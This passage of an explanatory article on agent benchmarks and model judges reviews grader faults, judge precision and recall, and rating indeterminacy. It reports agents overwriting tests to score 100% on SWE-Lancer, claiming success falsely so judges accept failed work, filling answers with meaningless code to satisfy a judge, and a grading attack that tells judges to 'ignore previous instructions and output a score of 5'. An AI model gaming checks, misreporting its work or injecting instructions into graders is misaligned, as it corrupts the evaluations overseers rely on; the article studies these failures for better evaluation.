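Graders can also reject correct numerical answers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". It scored 95% after Anthropic corrected the grading and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, so the grader accounts for only part of the difference. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a task in which the agent is told to compare gene activity between patients and a control group. The reference program also adjusts for sex, which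 the instruction doesn't mention, so an agent that follows the instruction can get a different answer.

### What audits and repairs change

Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten agent benchmarks and found seven whose checks could misjudge the outcome. They also used it to correct CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The errors went in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
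|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| KernelBench | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The checker looked for an attack command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving anything |

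A sound check can also go out of date. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. People and language models had reviewed the tasks before release, but 28 still needed repair, some for more than one reason. In 43% of these, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package. In 57%, the instructions and the check disagreed, and in 29%, the task's memory, time or other settings interfered.

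Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both the old version and the repaired one. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958, but some agents moved by up to three places. They report that accuracy rose by more than ten points, which can't be typical, because the line they fitted to the results predicts 64.5% on the repaired version for an agent that scored 60% on the old one. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the old faults had mainly lowered the scores of agents good enough to solve them.

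Time limits also affect which attempts pass. More than half of the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower with one harness (the program that gives a model its tools) than with another. A longer time limit closed the gap, so scores under the shorter limit had depended on speed as well as correctness.

Designers can catch some faults by writing a reference solution and running it through the check, as Anthropic recommends. If the solution fails, the task or the check is faulty. Even a check that accepts the solution may reject other good answers or accept bad ones. The reference can also be wrong in the same way as the check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces such errors, which appear both when a program generates the reference and when the benchmark replays it.

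### What the final state cannot show

Suppose the flight program cancels the Monday ticket before checking whether Tuesday's flight has a free seat. If Tuesday's flight is full, the customer has no flight. If it has a seat, the final database is the same as a careful program's, so an outcome check can't distinguish the lucky attempt from the careful one.

Running the task again may not expose the reckless program. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task. The GPT-4o agent passed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% eight times in a row, so the measure reveals inconsistency. But each attempt starts from the same database, and if Tuesday's flight has a free seat there, the reckless program passes every time. A designer could expose it by repeating the request with Tuesday's flight full.

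The final state can also hide a broken rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which violates the company's policy, and still get full marks. Planning researchers have a precise version of this problem, because some actions take time and a condition such as a minimum battery charge must hold throughout. Howey and colleagues give the example

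$$t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0 \quad \text{for } 0 < t < 3.$$

The left side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, so checking both ends finds nothing wrong, but it is −1 at $t = 1$.

An agent can also cause harm outside the state that the benchmark inspects. If the benchmark compares only bookings, an agent that updates the right booking but emails the customer's details to a stranger will pass. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise checking what should have stayed the same as well as what should have changed. This catches an agent that alters another customer's booking, but not one that causes harm the simulation doesn't record.

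Such problems are easier to see if a benchmark reports them separately. Princeton HAL's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* page lists the model's accuracy on a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks (42.3%) separately from its safety score (0.81 out of 1). Readers can then decide how much a broken rule should count against a correct result.

### Checking events along the way

A check can inspect some of the steps without prescribing all of them. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, define *milestones*, events that must happen, and *minefields*, events that must not. In one task, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. There are four milestones:

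1. The mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts for the right person, before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right number and text, after both of these.
4. The message appears in the phone's database.

An agent that first tries to send the message, gets an error and then turns on the service can still reach all four. Each milestone gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an event matches it, and the program looks for the match with the highest average that respects the order. The final score is

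$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{milestone average} & \text{if the agent avoids every minefield} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Minefields mostly appear in impossible tasks. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, which hit a minefield and reduced its score to zero.

Milestones bring back some of the problems of recorded actions. An agent that found the phone number without searching the contacts would miss the second milestone and lose up to a quarter of the score. Partial credit can also make failures look like successes. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox task as a success if the score is above 0.55. With four milestones, an agent can miss one completely, score 0.75 and still pass.

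Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, check only *write actions*, the ones that change something, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event. The agent can read as much as it likes in any order. For the write actions, the checker applies these rules:

- The agent must use each writing tool exactly as often as the reference does.
- Fixed details such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model compares free text.
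- An action that depends on another must come after it, but independent actions can come in any order.
- Where the task sets a time, the action must fall between 5 seconds before it and 25 seconds after it.

An agent's write actions can reveal things that the final state hides. If an agent puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it, the final calendar is right, but the extra write actions show the mistake. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the task. A corrected calendar entry usually does no harm, but nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong person.

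Froger and colleagues tested the checker on 450 hand-labelled attempts. Of the attempts it accepted, 99% were labelled successes, and it accepted 95% of all labelled successes. But the checker treats no two write actions as equivalent, so an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference uses the Chats app. The labellers gave each attempt the verdict the checker was supposed to give. If they followed the same rule, these figures don't show how often the checker rejects acceptable actions.

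Using a language model to check free text also created a way to cheat. When Froger and colleagues trained an agent with the checker as its reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code that contained no useful information. The language model accepted these answers until the researchers added a check on the style of the message.

*Prefix Executability* (2026) comes closer to plan validation. Its verifier checks an agent's plan before any step runs and rejects it if, for example, a step uses information the agent hasn't yet collected or a tool without the prior authorisation it needs. It would catch a ticket change planned before the fee check if somebody had written down that the check must come first.

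### Writing tasks with only one right outcome

The simplest way to avoid false rejections is to write tasks so that only one result is correct. Yao and colleagues did this by specifying the customer's preferences in detail. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, looked for ambiguities and revised the instruction until they were certain none remained. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with few or no successes.

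Gaia2's tasks are similarly precise. In one, the user asks which city most of their friends live in. The prompt defines a friend as anyone the user has chatted with one-to-one, and specifies that the agent should break ties by giving the first city alphabetically. This makes the answer easy to check, but few people would ask the question that way. A real user would leave the agent to decide what counts as a friend or to ask, and the benchmark doesn't test how well the agent would do either.

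Gaia2 has a separate group of ambiguous or impossible tasks, in which the agent should report the problem. But the prompt has to include an instruction to report ambiguities, since users differ in how often they want to be asked. So these tasks test whether an agent notices a problem when told to look for one, not whether it knows when to ask. τ-bench leaves more of that decision to the agent, which can't see the customer's instruction and has to find out the customer's preferences in conversation. Even so, an agent that guesses the preferences correctly gets the same score as one that asks.

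Repairs can also narrow a task. In one Terminal-Bench task, the check required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions didn't say so. Buchanan and colleagues added the requirement to the instructions. This made the check fair, but it ruled out solutions that were acceptable under the old wording. If the exact bytes didn't matter to the task, they could have relaxed the check instead.

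A high score on tasks with one right outcome is little evidence of how well an agent handles other tasks. Suppose 30% of a company's requests have a single right outcome and an agent handles 90% of those correctly. Without evidence about the other requests, its validity rate across all requests could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

A designer can cover more requests by checking conditions instead of comparing the whole final state. For the flight, the program could require exactly one ticket for Tuesday, none for Monday, a total cost below a limit and no changes to other bookings. Changing the ticket and rebooking it would both pass, even though they leave different records. CVE-Bench similarly accepts any of several specified attacks on a website. But conditions can't easily cover everything an agent writes. A program can check that a message to the customer mentions the fee, but not whether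 the explanation is clear or misleading.

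## How well do model judges recognise acceptable actions?

A language model can assess the clarity of a message and accept an action that nobody listed, so developers use model judges to grade actions, whole trajectories and written answers. The quality of the verdicts depends partly on what the developer shows the judge. For the flight request, each choice makes a different mistake more likely:

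| What the judge sees | A mistake this invites |
|---|---|
| The request and the agent's final message | Accepting "Your flight is now on Tuesday" when the agent changed nothing |
| The request and every step | Believing the agent's own account of a step that failed |
| One reference ("change the ticket") | Rejecting a rebooking at the same price |
| Several references | Rejecting an acceptable action that is still missing from the list |
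| A rubric (a list of criteria) | Repeating any mistake or omission in the criteria |

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A small judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It flagged the correct runs just as often, so it could not tell the faulty runs from the correct ones, because both contained the same requests and replies.

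The judge's instructions also affect how well it separates faulty runs from correct ones. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than correct ones. When Mohammadi told it to check each step, the difference was 100 points, meaning it flagged every faulty run and no correct ones. Such a result is unlikely elsewhere, because real trajectories are messier than those from a scripted support desk.

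### Judges and experts on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 model judges with human experts. Six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories produced by agents on five web benchmarks, with the agents based on four language models. A second annotator relabelled some of the trajectories and agreed with the first on 89.3% of those.

In the table, precision is the share of accepted attempts that the experts also considered successful, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the grader accepted. False acceptances lower precision, and false rejections lower recall.

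| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

The rules reject almost half of the successful attempts. For example, one task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule requires the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the same name in a full sentence. The judges accept many more of the successful attempts, but about three in ten of the attempts they accept are failures, and the share is higher for some judges.

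Overall agreement with the experts would not show this difference. If 300 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, then at the rates in the table GPT-4o would wrongly accept about 108 attempts and wrongly reject 51, while the rules would wrongly accept 32 and wrongly reject 132. Both would agree with the experts about 84% of the time, whereas a grader that rejected everything would agree with them 70% of the time.

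Precision and recall also determine how far a grader distorts the success rate:

$$\frac{\text{judged success rate}}{\text{true success rate}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The ratio of accepted to successful attempts equals recall divided by precision, because accepted attempts times precision and successful attempts times recall both give the number of correctly accepted attempts. This ratio is about 1.19 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for the rules, so the judge overstates success by almost a fifth and the rules understate it by a third. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a judge is good, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections may cancel out.

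A judge's precision depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as on the judge's error rates. In the example above, GPT-4o accepts about 15% of failed attempts. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 37% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 96% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Precision may therefore be higher than these figures for today's better agents, unless their failures are also harder to notice.

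Many false acceptances occurred because the judge accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, the agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one in the first row but wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge accepted this claim. In another, the agent put cereal in the shopping cart without buying it, and the judge described the cereal as purchased. Judges were even worse at identifying possible harm. The experts agreed with only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's flags for unnecessary actions that could have side effects.

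Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge that ignores the agent's final message, because such messages often contain false claims. It works in three steps:

1. A model lists the requirements in the task.
2. It describes each screenshot and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

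On 300 tasks on live websites, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgements 85.7% of the time when it used OpenAI's o4-mini. Xue and colleagues also ran it on the AgentRewardBench trajectories, where its precision rose to 82.0%, close to the rules' precision. The table shows the success rates that different graders gave the same four agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge | WebJudge with o4-mini |
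|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 14.5% |

WebJudge's higher precision came with lower recall. These success rates and its precision on WebArena (81.2%) imply a recall of only about 58% with o4-mini. With GPT-4o, the same method was more lenient, with a precision of 72.6% and an implied recall of about 82%.

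The errors also differ between agents. Compared with the experts, the rules score Claude 24 points lower but Qwen only four points lower, while the GPT-4o judge scores Qwen 19 points higher and the GPT-4o agent eight points higher. As a result, the rules and the GPT-4o judge both rank Qwen above GPT-4o, unlike the experts. WebJudge with o4-mini ranks the agents in the right order, but it reduces Claude's lead over GPT-4o from about 13 points to one.

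### Newer judges

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) introduces *MobileJudgeBench*, which tests model judges on 931 trajectories from phone agents. Annotators labelled 52.8% of the trajectories successful, and agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their disagreements. The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, given simple instructions and up to 48 screenshots per trajectory. It agreed with the final labels 90.9% of the time. Showing a judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one improved accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

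More elaborate methods didn't consistently do better. The choice of model often mattered more, and one method's accuracy ranged from 80.1% to 90.6% depending on the model. Wang and colleagues examined how two of the models judged the hardest cases, and found that one mostly rejected good attempts while the other mostly accepted bad ones.

Among the measures tested, accuracy was a good predictor of whether a judge would rank agents correctly, but precision alone was not associated with correct rankings. A precise judge can still reject many of one agent's successes and few of another's, as WebJudge did on WebArena. Accuracy is more informative here than on most benchmarks because about half of the attempts succeeded, so a judge that rejected everything would be only 47% accurate.

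Some newer judges agree with people even more often. *iPrefBench*, a 2026 benchmark for phone agents that adapt to their users, reports 97% agreement between its judge and human annotators on 100 trajectories. The judge used a rubric and the annotators assessed the same criteria, so the result shows that the judge can apply the rubric, but not whether the rubric rejects some acceptable actions.

A judge can be too strict even when it sees the whole trajectory. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment. On 100 trajectories labelled by five people, its judge found all 57 violations that the annotators unanimously identified, but it also flagged nine of the 26 trajectories that most annotators considered acceptable. Eight of those nine had been flagged by at least one annotator, so the judge was too strict mainly where people disagreed.

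### Questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge may lack the knowledge needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 questions on finance, maths and reasoning. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models then served as judges. The researchers could therefore compare a model's judgments on questions it had answered correctly with those on questions it had got wrong.

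The table shows GPT-4o's results when it had to choose the correct answer from a pair. The figures are Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement with the experts).

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a correct reference, GPT-4o was much worse at judging answers to questions that it couldn't answer itself. Giving it an expert's answer restored most of the agreement, so these questions being harder to grade can't be the main reason, though it may contribute. Giving it its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse, because it then compared other answers with its own mistake.

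Whether the reference is correct matters more than whether a person wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given a human reference, 0.61 when given GPT-4o's verified answer, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References can also be wrong by accident. Of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with one set of questions, 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

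GPT-4o and the other judges are old models, and newer ones can answer many more questions. But an agent judge can lack information that greater general ability wouldn't supply. If it hasn't been told that an airline requires a fee check before a ticket change, it can't detect that an agent changed the ticket too early. The airline's rules would supply this information more directly than a recorded action would.

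### When a reference leads the judge astray

The questions in *No Free Labels* were designed to have one correct answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared questions of that kind with news summaries, which can be correct in many ways. They gave a judge the source material, a correct reference, both or neither. The source material was the news article being summarised or, for a question, a passage of background knowledge.

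The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad items the judge flags and the share of good items it does not flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Extra material | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | about 0.90 |

A reference was the most useful input for questions with one answer, but it didn't help with summaries. Adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it had both. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated true details missing from the reference as unsupported, even when the article confirmed them.

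The summary result comes from one dataset and one judge, although repeating the conditions with a reference twice gave nearly the same scores. On the questions, the reference helps partly simply because a correct answer repeats it.

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that translation scores have a similar problem. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. If the reference translation made the proposal Mohan's, a translation that kept the ambiguity would look wrong.

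One study tested COMET, a learned score that compares a translation with both its source and a reference. It kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For German-to-English translation, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 when the source was replaced and to 0.43 when the reference was replaced. Across all the languages, replacing the reference had more than ten times the effect of replacing the source.

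COMET clearly relies heavily on the reference. But the test replaced the reference with an unrelated sentence, which is an extreme change, so it doesn't show how much COMET would lower a translation's score for differing from a correct reference. A better test would replace the reference with another correct translation. COMET is also not a general language model. Huang and colleagues (2024) tested language models in an experiment reviewed by Gain and colleagues. References consistently improved the models' judgments of translations, while the source text sometimes made them worse. In the 2025 translation evaluation, a model judge also did better with a reference than without one.

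These results are compatible if a reference helps only when it contains what all acceptable answers have in common. Good translations share a meaning, but good summaries can select different facts, and acceptable actions can differ even more. A judge of the flight program could therefore use the required result, a single ticket for Tuesday, as its reference. If it used the recorded steps instead, it would be more likely to reject rebooking.

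Even several references can miss correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against references produced 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. For 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. These results support using a judge only for actions that don't match a reference, and giving it the rules and facts of the case.

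### Writing instructions for a judge

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, compared the errors that models found in English–Russian translations with those found by professional linguists. With brief instructions, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 34.2. Full definitions of each type of error lowered the score to 31.2, but adding short examples to the definitions raised it to 39.3. Full worked examples consistently helped only when they had been carefully checked. Examples based on less careful annotations reduced the score to 37.0.

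The best system combined three models and scored 52.1, while a linguist compared with other linguists scored 45.5. The linguists' low score shows that experts often mark different errors. The system cost about a twentieth as much as the linguists, but was less accurate at ranking pairs of translations by the severity of their errors (69.3% against 75.3%). Unlike a list of references, it can find errors in a translation that nobody has seen before.

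### Unstable scores and shared mistakes

A judge may give the same answer different scores when asked again. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) had 12 models score each response ten times. The most consistent judges gave their most common score for a response only 70–80% of the time, and some only 40–50%. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found low consistency across several kinds of writing task.

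Many scores were also too similar to be useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the better of two responses (according to GPT-4) a higher score in 50.1% of cases and the same score in 42.5%. Girrbach and colleagues reduced both problems by using the probability $p(i)$ that the model assigns to each possible score $i$:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_i i \cdot p(i)$$

If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 8 and 40% to a score of 7, the probability-weighted average is always 7.6, whereas a sampled score would vary between 7 and 8. The average is repeatable, but it can still be wrong every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes an earlier study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with people's.

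Judges also tend to favour their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that models accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. The difference was largest when the judge had no reference answer or used its own as the reference. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later research linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not just to which model wrote it. If so, a judge might mark down an acceptable action because it is unusual. Xue and colleagues expect less of this bias when a judge looks mainly at screenshots, because screenshots come from the website.

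Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 cases from a health benchmark in which a specialised judge was wrong. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Across the study's datasets, the median score of the three models never beat the single most accurate judge, although that judge had the advantage of being picked in hindsight. Popov and colleagues got better results by combining models, but they used another model to merge lists of errors instead of taking a vote.

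Disagreement between model judges can at least show which cases people should check. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet disagreed about the verdict or the type of fault in 74 of 150 trajectories. People reviewed all 74, along with 30 on which the models agreed. Checking cases of agreement matters because both models can be wrong.

### How to fool a grader that has no reference

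A single cheerful reply could fool ADEM, and scores for corrected grammar have similar weaknesses. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2025) attacked several scores that don't use references. In earlier tests, these scores had mostly correlated above 0.9 with human rankings of ordinary systems.

A score called SOME combines grammar, fluency and preservation of meaning, but gives meaning a weight of only 2%. Goto and colleagues exploited this by answering every input with "The weather is mild." This scored 1.013, while the best real system scored 0.846. Another score is based on whether a language model assigns the new sentence a higher probability than the original and whether most of the wording is unchanged. For "You will be interesting in this job?", replacing "You" with "What" earned the maximum score.

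For language models used as judges, the "correction" was an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output a score of 5. It ranked first in five of the six set-ups tested. An agent could do something similar if the judge reads the agent's messages or a web page the agent has edited.

Goto and colleagues suggest averaging the ranks from several scores, because most attacks fool only one kind of score. Averaging pushed the fake systems down, but in the ranking based on all nine scores, the system that told judges to output a 5 still finished above five of the ten real systems. Six of the nine scores came from language models, so one trick could affect most of the scores being averaged.

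### What happens when an agent trains on the verdicts

Lù and colleagues emphasise precision because developers often use a judge to select training examples. If a judge has a precision of 70%, three in ten of the selected examples show the agent failing. False rejections discard good attempts, which does less harm as long as the accepted ones are still varied. But if the judge always rejects rebooking, the training data will contain no examples of it, and the agent may learn to avoid it, just as it would with a single reference.

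In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict is the reward. Suppose a judge accepts every kind of acceptable action 83% of the time and every kind of unacceptable action 15% of the time. Acceptable actions then receive 0.68 more reward on average than unacceptable ones, so training still moves the agent in the right direction, though more slowly than with perfect verdicts.

Errors that favour one particular kind of action are more dangerous. An agent might succeed in 50% of its attempts and, in another 1%, falsely report success in a way that the judge always believes. If the judge accepts 80% of the real successes and rejects all other failures, its precision is 40/41, or about 98%. But an agent that always makes the false report would receive an average reward of 1, compared with 0.8 for one that always succeeds. Training can therefore push the agent towards the false report, and if the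 agent ends up making it every time, the judge's precision falls to zero.

Similarly, Froger and colleagues' agent learned to satisfy a judge with meaningless code. More accurate judges may still produce better agents on average. When Wang and colleagues used judges to provide the reward on AndroidWorld, the more accurate the judge, the better the agent trained with it.

Bad verdicts can also do harm when they aren't used for training. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%, and giving the model an accurate list of the unmet requirements raised it to 90%.

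A test of the judge before training covers only the kinds of attempt the agent was making then. People therefore need to check new samples of accepted attempts as training continues, especially when the reward rises suddenly. They also need to check rejected attempts, or developers won't notice if the agent is losing an acceptable way of doing the task.

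## How can a judge be tested when more than one verdict is reasonable?

To test a model judge, developers usually ask several people to label each action. They treat the majority label as correct and count how often the judge gives the same one. This works well when the question is whether an agent bought a second ticket, but less well when a careful person could defend either verdict. Suppose an airline requires "clear agreement" from the customer before a ticket change. The agent quotes the fee, the customer replies "I suppose so", and the agent changes the ticket. A rater may think "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are both reasonable, because the rule doesn't define "clear". If the form allows only one answer, the rater has to pick one, and a judge that picks the other loses a point.

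When two verdicts are reasonable, a test that records only one of them marks the judge wrong for giving the other. A match score has the same weakness. Adding raters doesn't fix this. If ten people all find both verdicts reasonable and seven happen to choose "unacceptable", the result looks like a 7–3 disagreement even though they all hold the same view.

### Letting raters tick both

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting ratings. In a forced choice, the rater must pick exactly one option. In a response set, the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable. With two options there are three possible response sets: only "acceptable", only "unacceptable", or both.

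An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three things that shape a forced-choice rating. One is interpretation, meaning the options a rater would tick after reading carefully. Another is error, as when a tired rater overlooks an option. The last is forced selection, the way a rater with two reasonable options settles on one. In symbols,

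$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the share of raters who hold each response set. $E$ contains the probabilities that a rater who holds one set reports another, and $F$ contains the probabilities that a rater who reports a given set picks each option. $O$ is the observed share of raters who picked each option.

Suppose 100 people rate the ticket change. A tenth of those who find both verdicts reasonable overlook "acceptable", and three quarters of those who report both choose "unacceptable" when they must pick one.

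| | Only "acceptable" | Only "unacceptable" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they would tick after careful reading | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| What they report, with errors | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| What they pick when forced | 39 | 61 | not allowed |

In the last row, 70 of the 100 raters find "acceptable" reasonable and 70 find "unacceptable" reasonable, although the row looks like a clear majority against the action.

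A split between two forced choices doesn't show how many raters find each verdict reasonable. If 40 of 100 raters choose "acceptable" and 60 choose "unacceptable", each rater may find only their chosen verdict reasonable, or all 100 may find both reasonable and have simply picked one. In the first case 40% of raters consider the action acceptable, and in the second all of them do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, forced choices reveal the response sets (the verdicts each rater finds reasonable) only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding a clearly defined "both are reasonable" option is enough.

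The model also assumes that all raters choose between the reasonable verdicts on a given item with the same probabilities. Real raters probably don't, since a cautious person may always choose "unacceptable" when in doubt.

### Same opinions, opposite verdicts

Suppose two judges assess the ticket change. A model's answer can vary from one attempt to the next, so a researcher can estimate a judge's share of each verdict by asking it repeatedly. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model ten times. Judge A has the same response sets as the people, but when both verdicts are reasonable to them, the people always choose "unacceptable" and judge A always chooses "acceptable". Judge B never considers both verdicts reasonable.

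| | Only "acceptable" | Only "unacceptable" | Both | Picks "acceptable" when forced | Ticks "acceptable" at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Judge A | 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

The choice of agreement measure decides which judge looks better:

| Measure | What it compares | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | The most common forced choice | B |
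| Kullback–Leibler divergence | The shares who picked each option when forced | B |
| Coverage | Whether the judge's usual pick is an option that at least half of people tick | equal |
| Mean squared error | The shares who tick each option | A |

Judge B gets a perfect score on the first two measures, although it misses half of what people think. Adjusting for chance with Cohen's kappa doesn't fix this, because kappa also starts from majority labels. On the last measure, judge A has an error of 0 and judge B has an error of $(0.8-0.3)^2 = 0.25$. The "unacceptable" option adds nothing to either error, because both judges and the people tick it 70% of the time.

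If the designer counts an action as acceptable when at least half of people tick "acceptable", judge A correctly accepts this action and judge B wrongly rejects it. The usual test would therefore select the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a judge whose response sets exactly match the raters' loses to one whose sets differ.

The designer chooses both the cut-off of one half and the option it applies to. In the table, 80% of people tick "acceptable" and 70% tick "unacceptable", so the action passes the rule "most people can defend it" but fails the rule "most people can't reasonably object". The first, more lenient rule seems right for a draft that the customer will see before anything happens, but the stricter one is safer for a payment that nobody can reverse.

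### How much difference it makes

In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They selected a judge with each agreement measure, then checked how well it did two jobs a developer would want it for, deciding which outputs to block and estimating how many outputs have some property, such as factual errors. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an example included with their published code, the standard method ranks the best judge, o3-mini, fourth.

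The 31% is the largest gap they found, and it depends on an assumption about people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so in the earlier version the researchers had to construct the human response sets. They varied the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have ticked the positive one. They took the plausible range from the models' own probabilities, which ran from about 0.1 to 0.53 when rating whether summaries were fluent, for instance. If the probability for people was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, Kullback–Leibler divergence selected judges almost as good as those selected with response sets. Response sets therefore help if people often see two reasonable answers, but these experiments don't measure how often they do.

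The comparison also favours response sets because the researchers used them to define which outputs a judge should have blocked. That is fair when the aim, as with an acceptable set, is to accept whatever enough people can defend. A company that wants its judge to break ties the way its staff do would have less reason to switch to response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues expect response sets to reduce raters' effort on yes-or-no questions, because raters no longer have to choose between two answers that seem equally reasonable. Questions with many options could take longer, since raters have to consider each option separately. Researchers need extra calls to the judge only if they want both kinds of rating. The greater demand is for more raters, because one to three ratings per item are too few to show how opinions vary.

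Researchers can save money in two ways. The first is to write instructions that settle ties in advance. In simulations, one rating per item with such instructions was as useful as three with instructions that left ties open. The airline could define clear agreement as a "yes" to a question that names the fee, though this would also rule out some conversations that most customers would find acceptable. The second is to keep an old forced-choice dataset and have people rate about 100 of its items with both forced choices and response sets. Researchers can then estimate how raters break ties and apply that estimate to the remaining items, which worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

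Careless ticking did less damage than forced selection in the simulations. Every judge is scored against the same flawed human ratings, so the errors affect the judges' scores more than their ranking. A designer still needs careful raters to measure a particular judge's accuracy.

### Partial credit for a minority view

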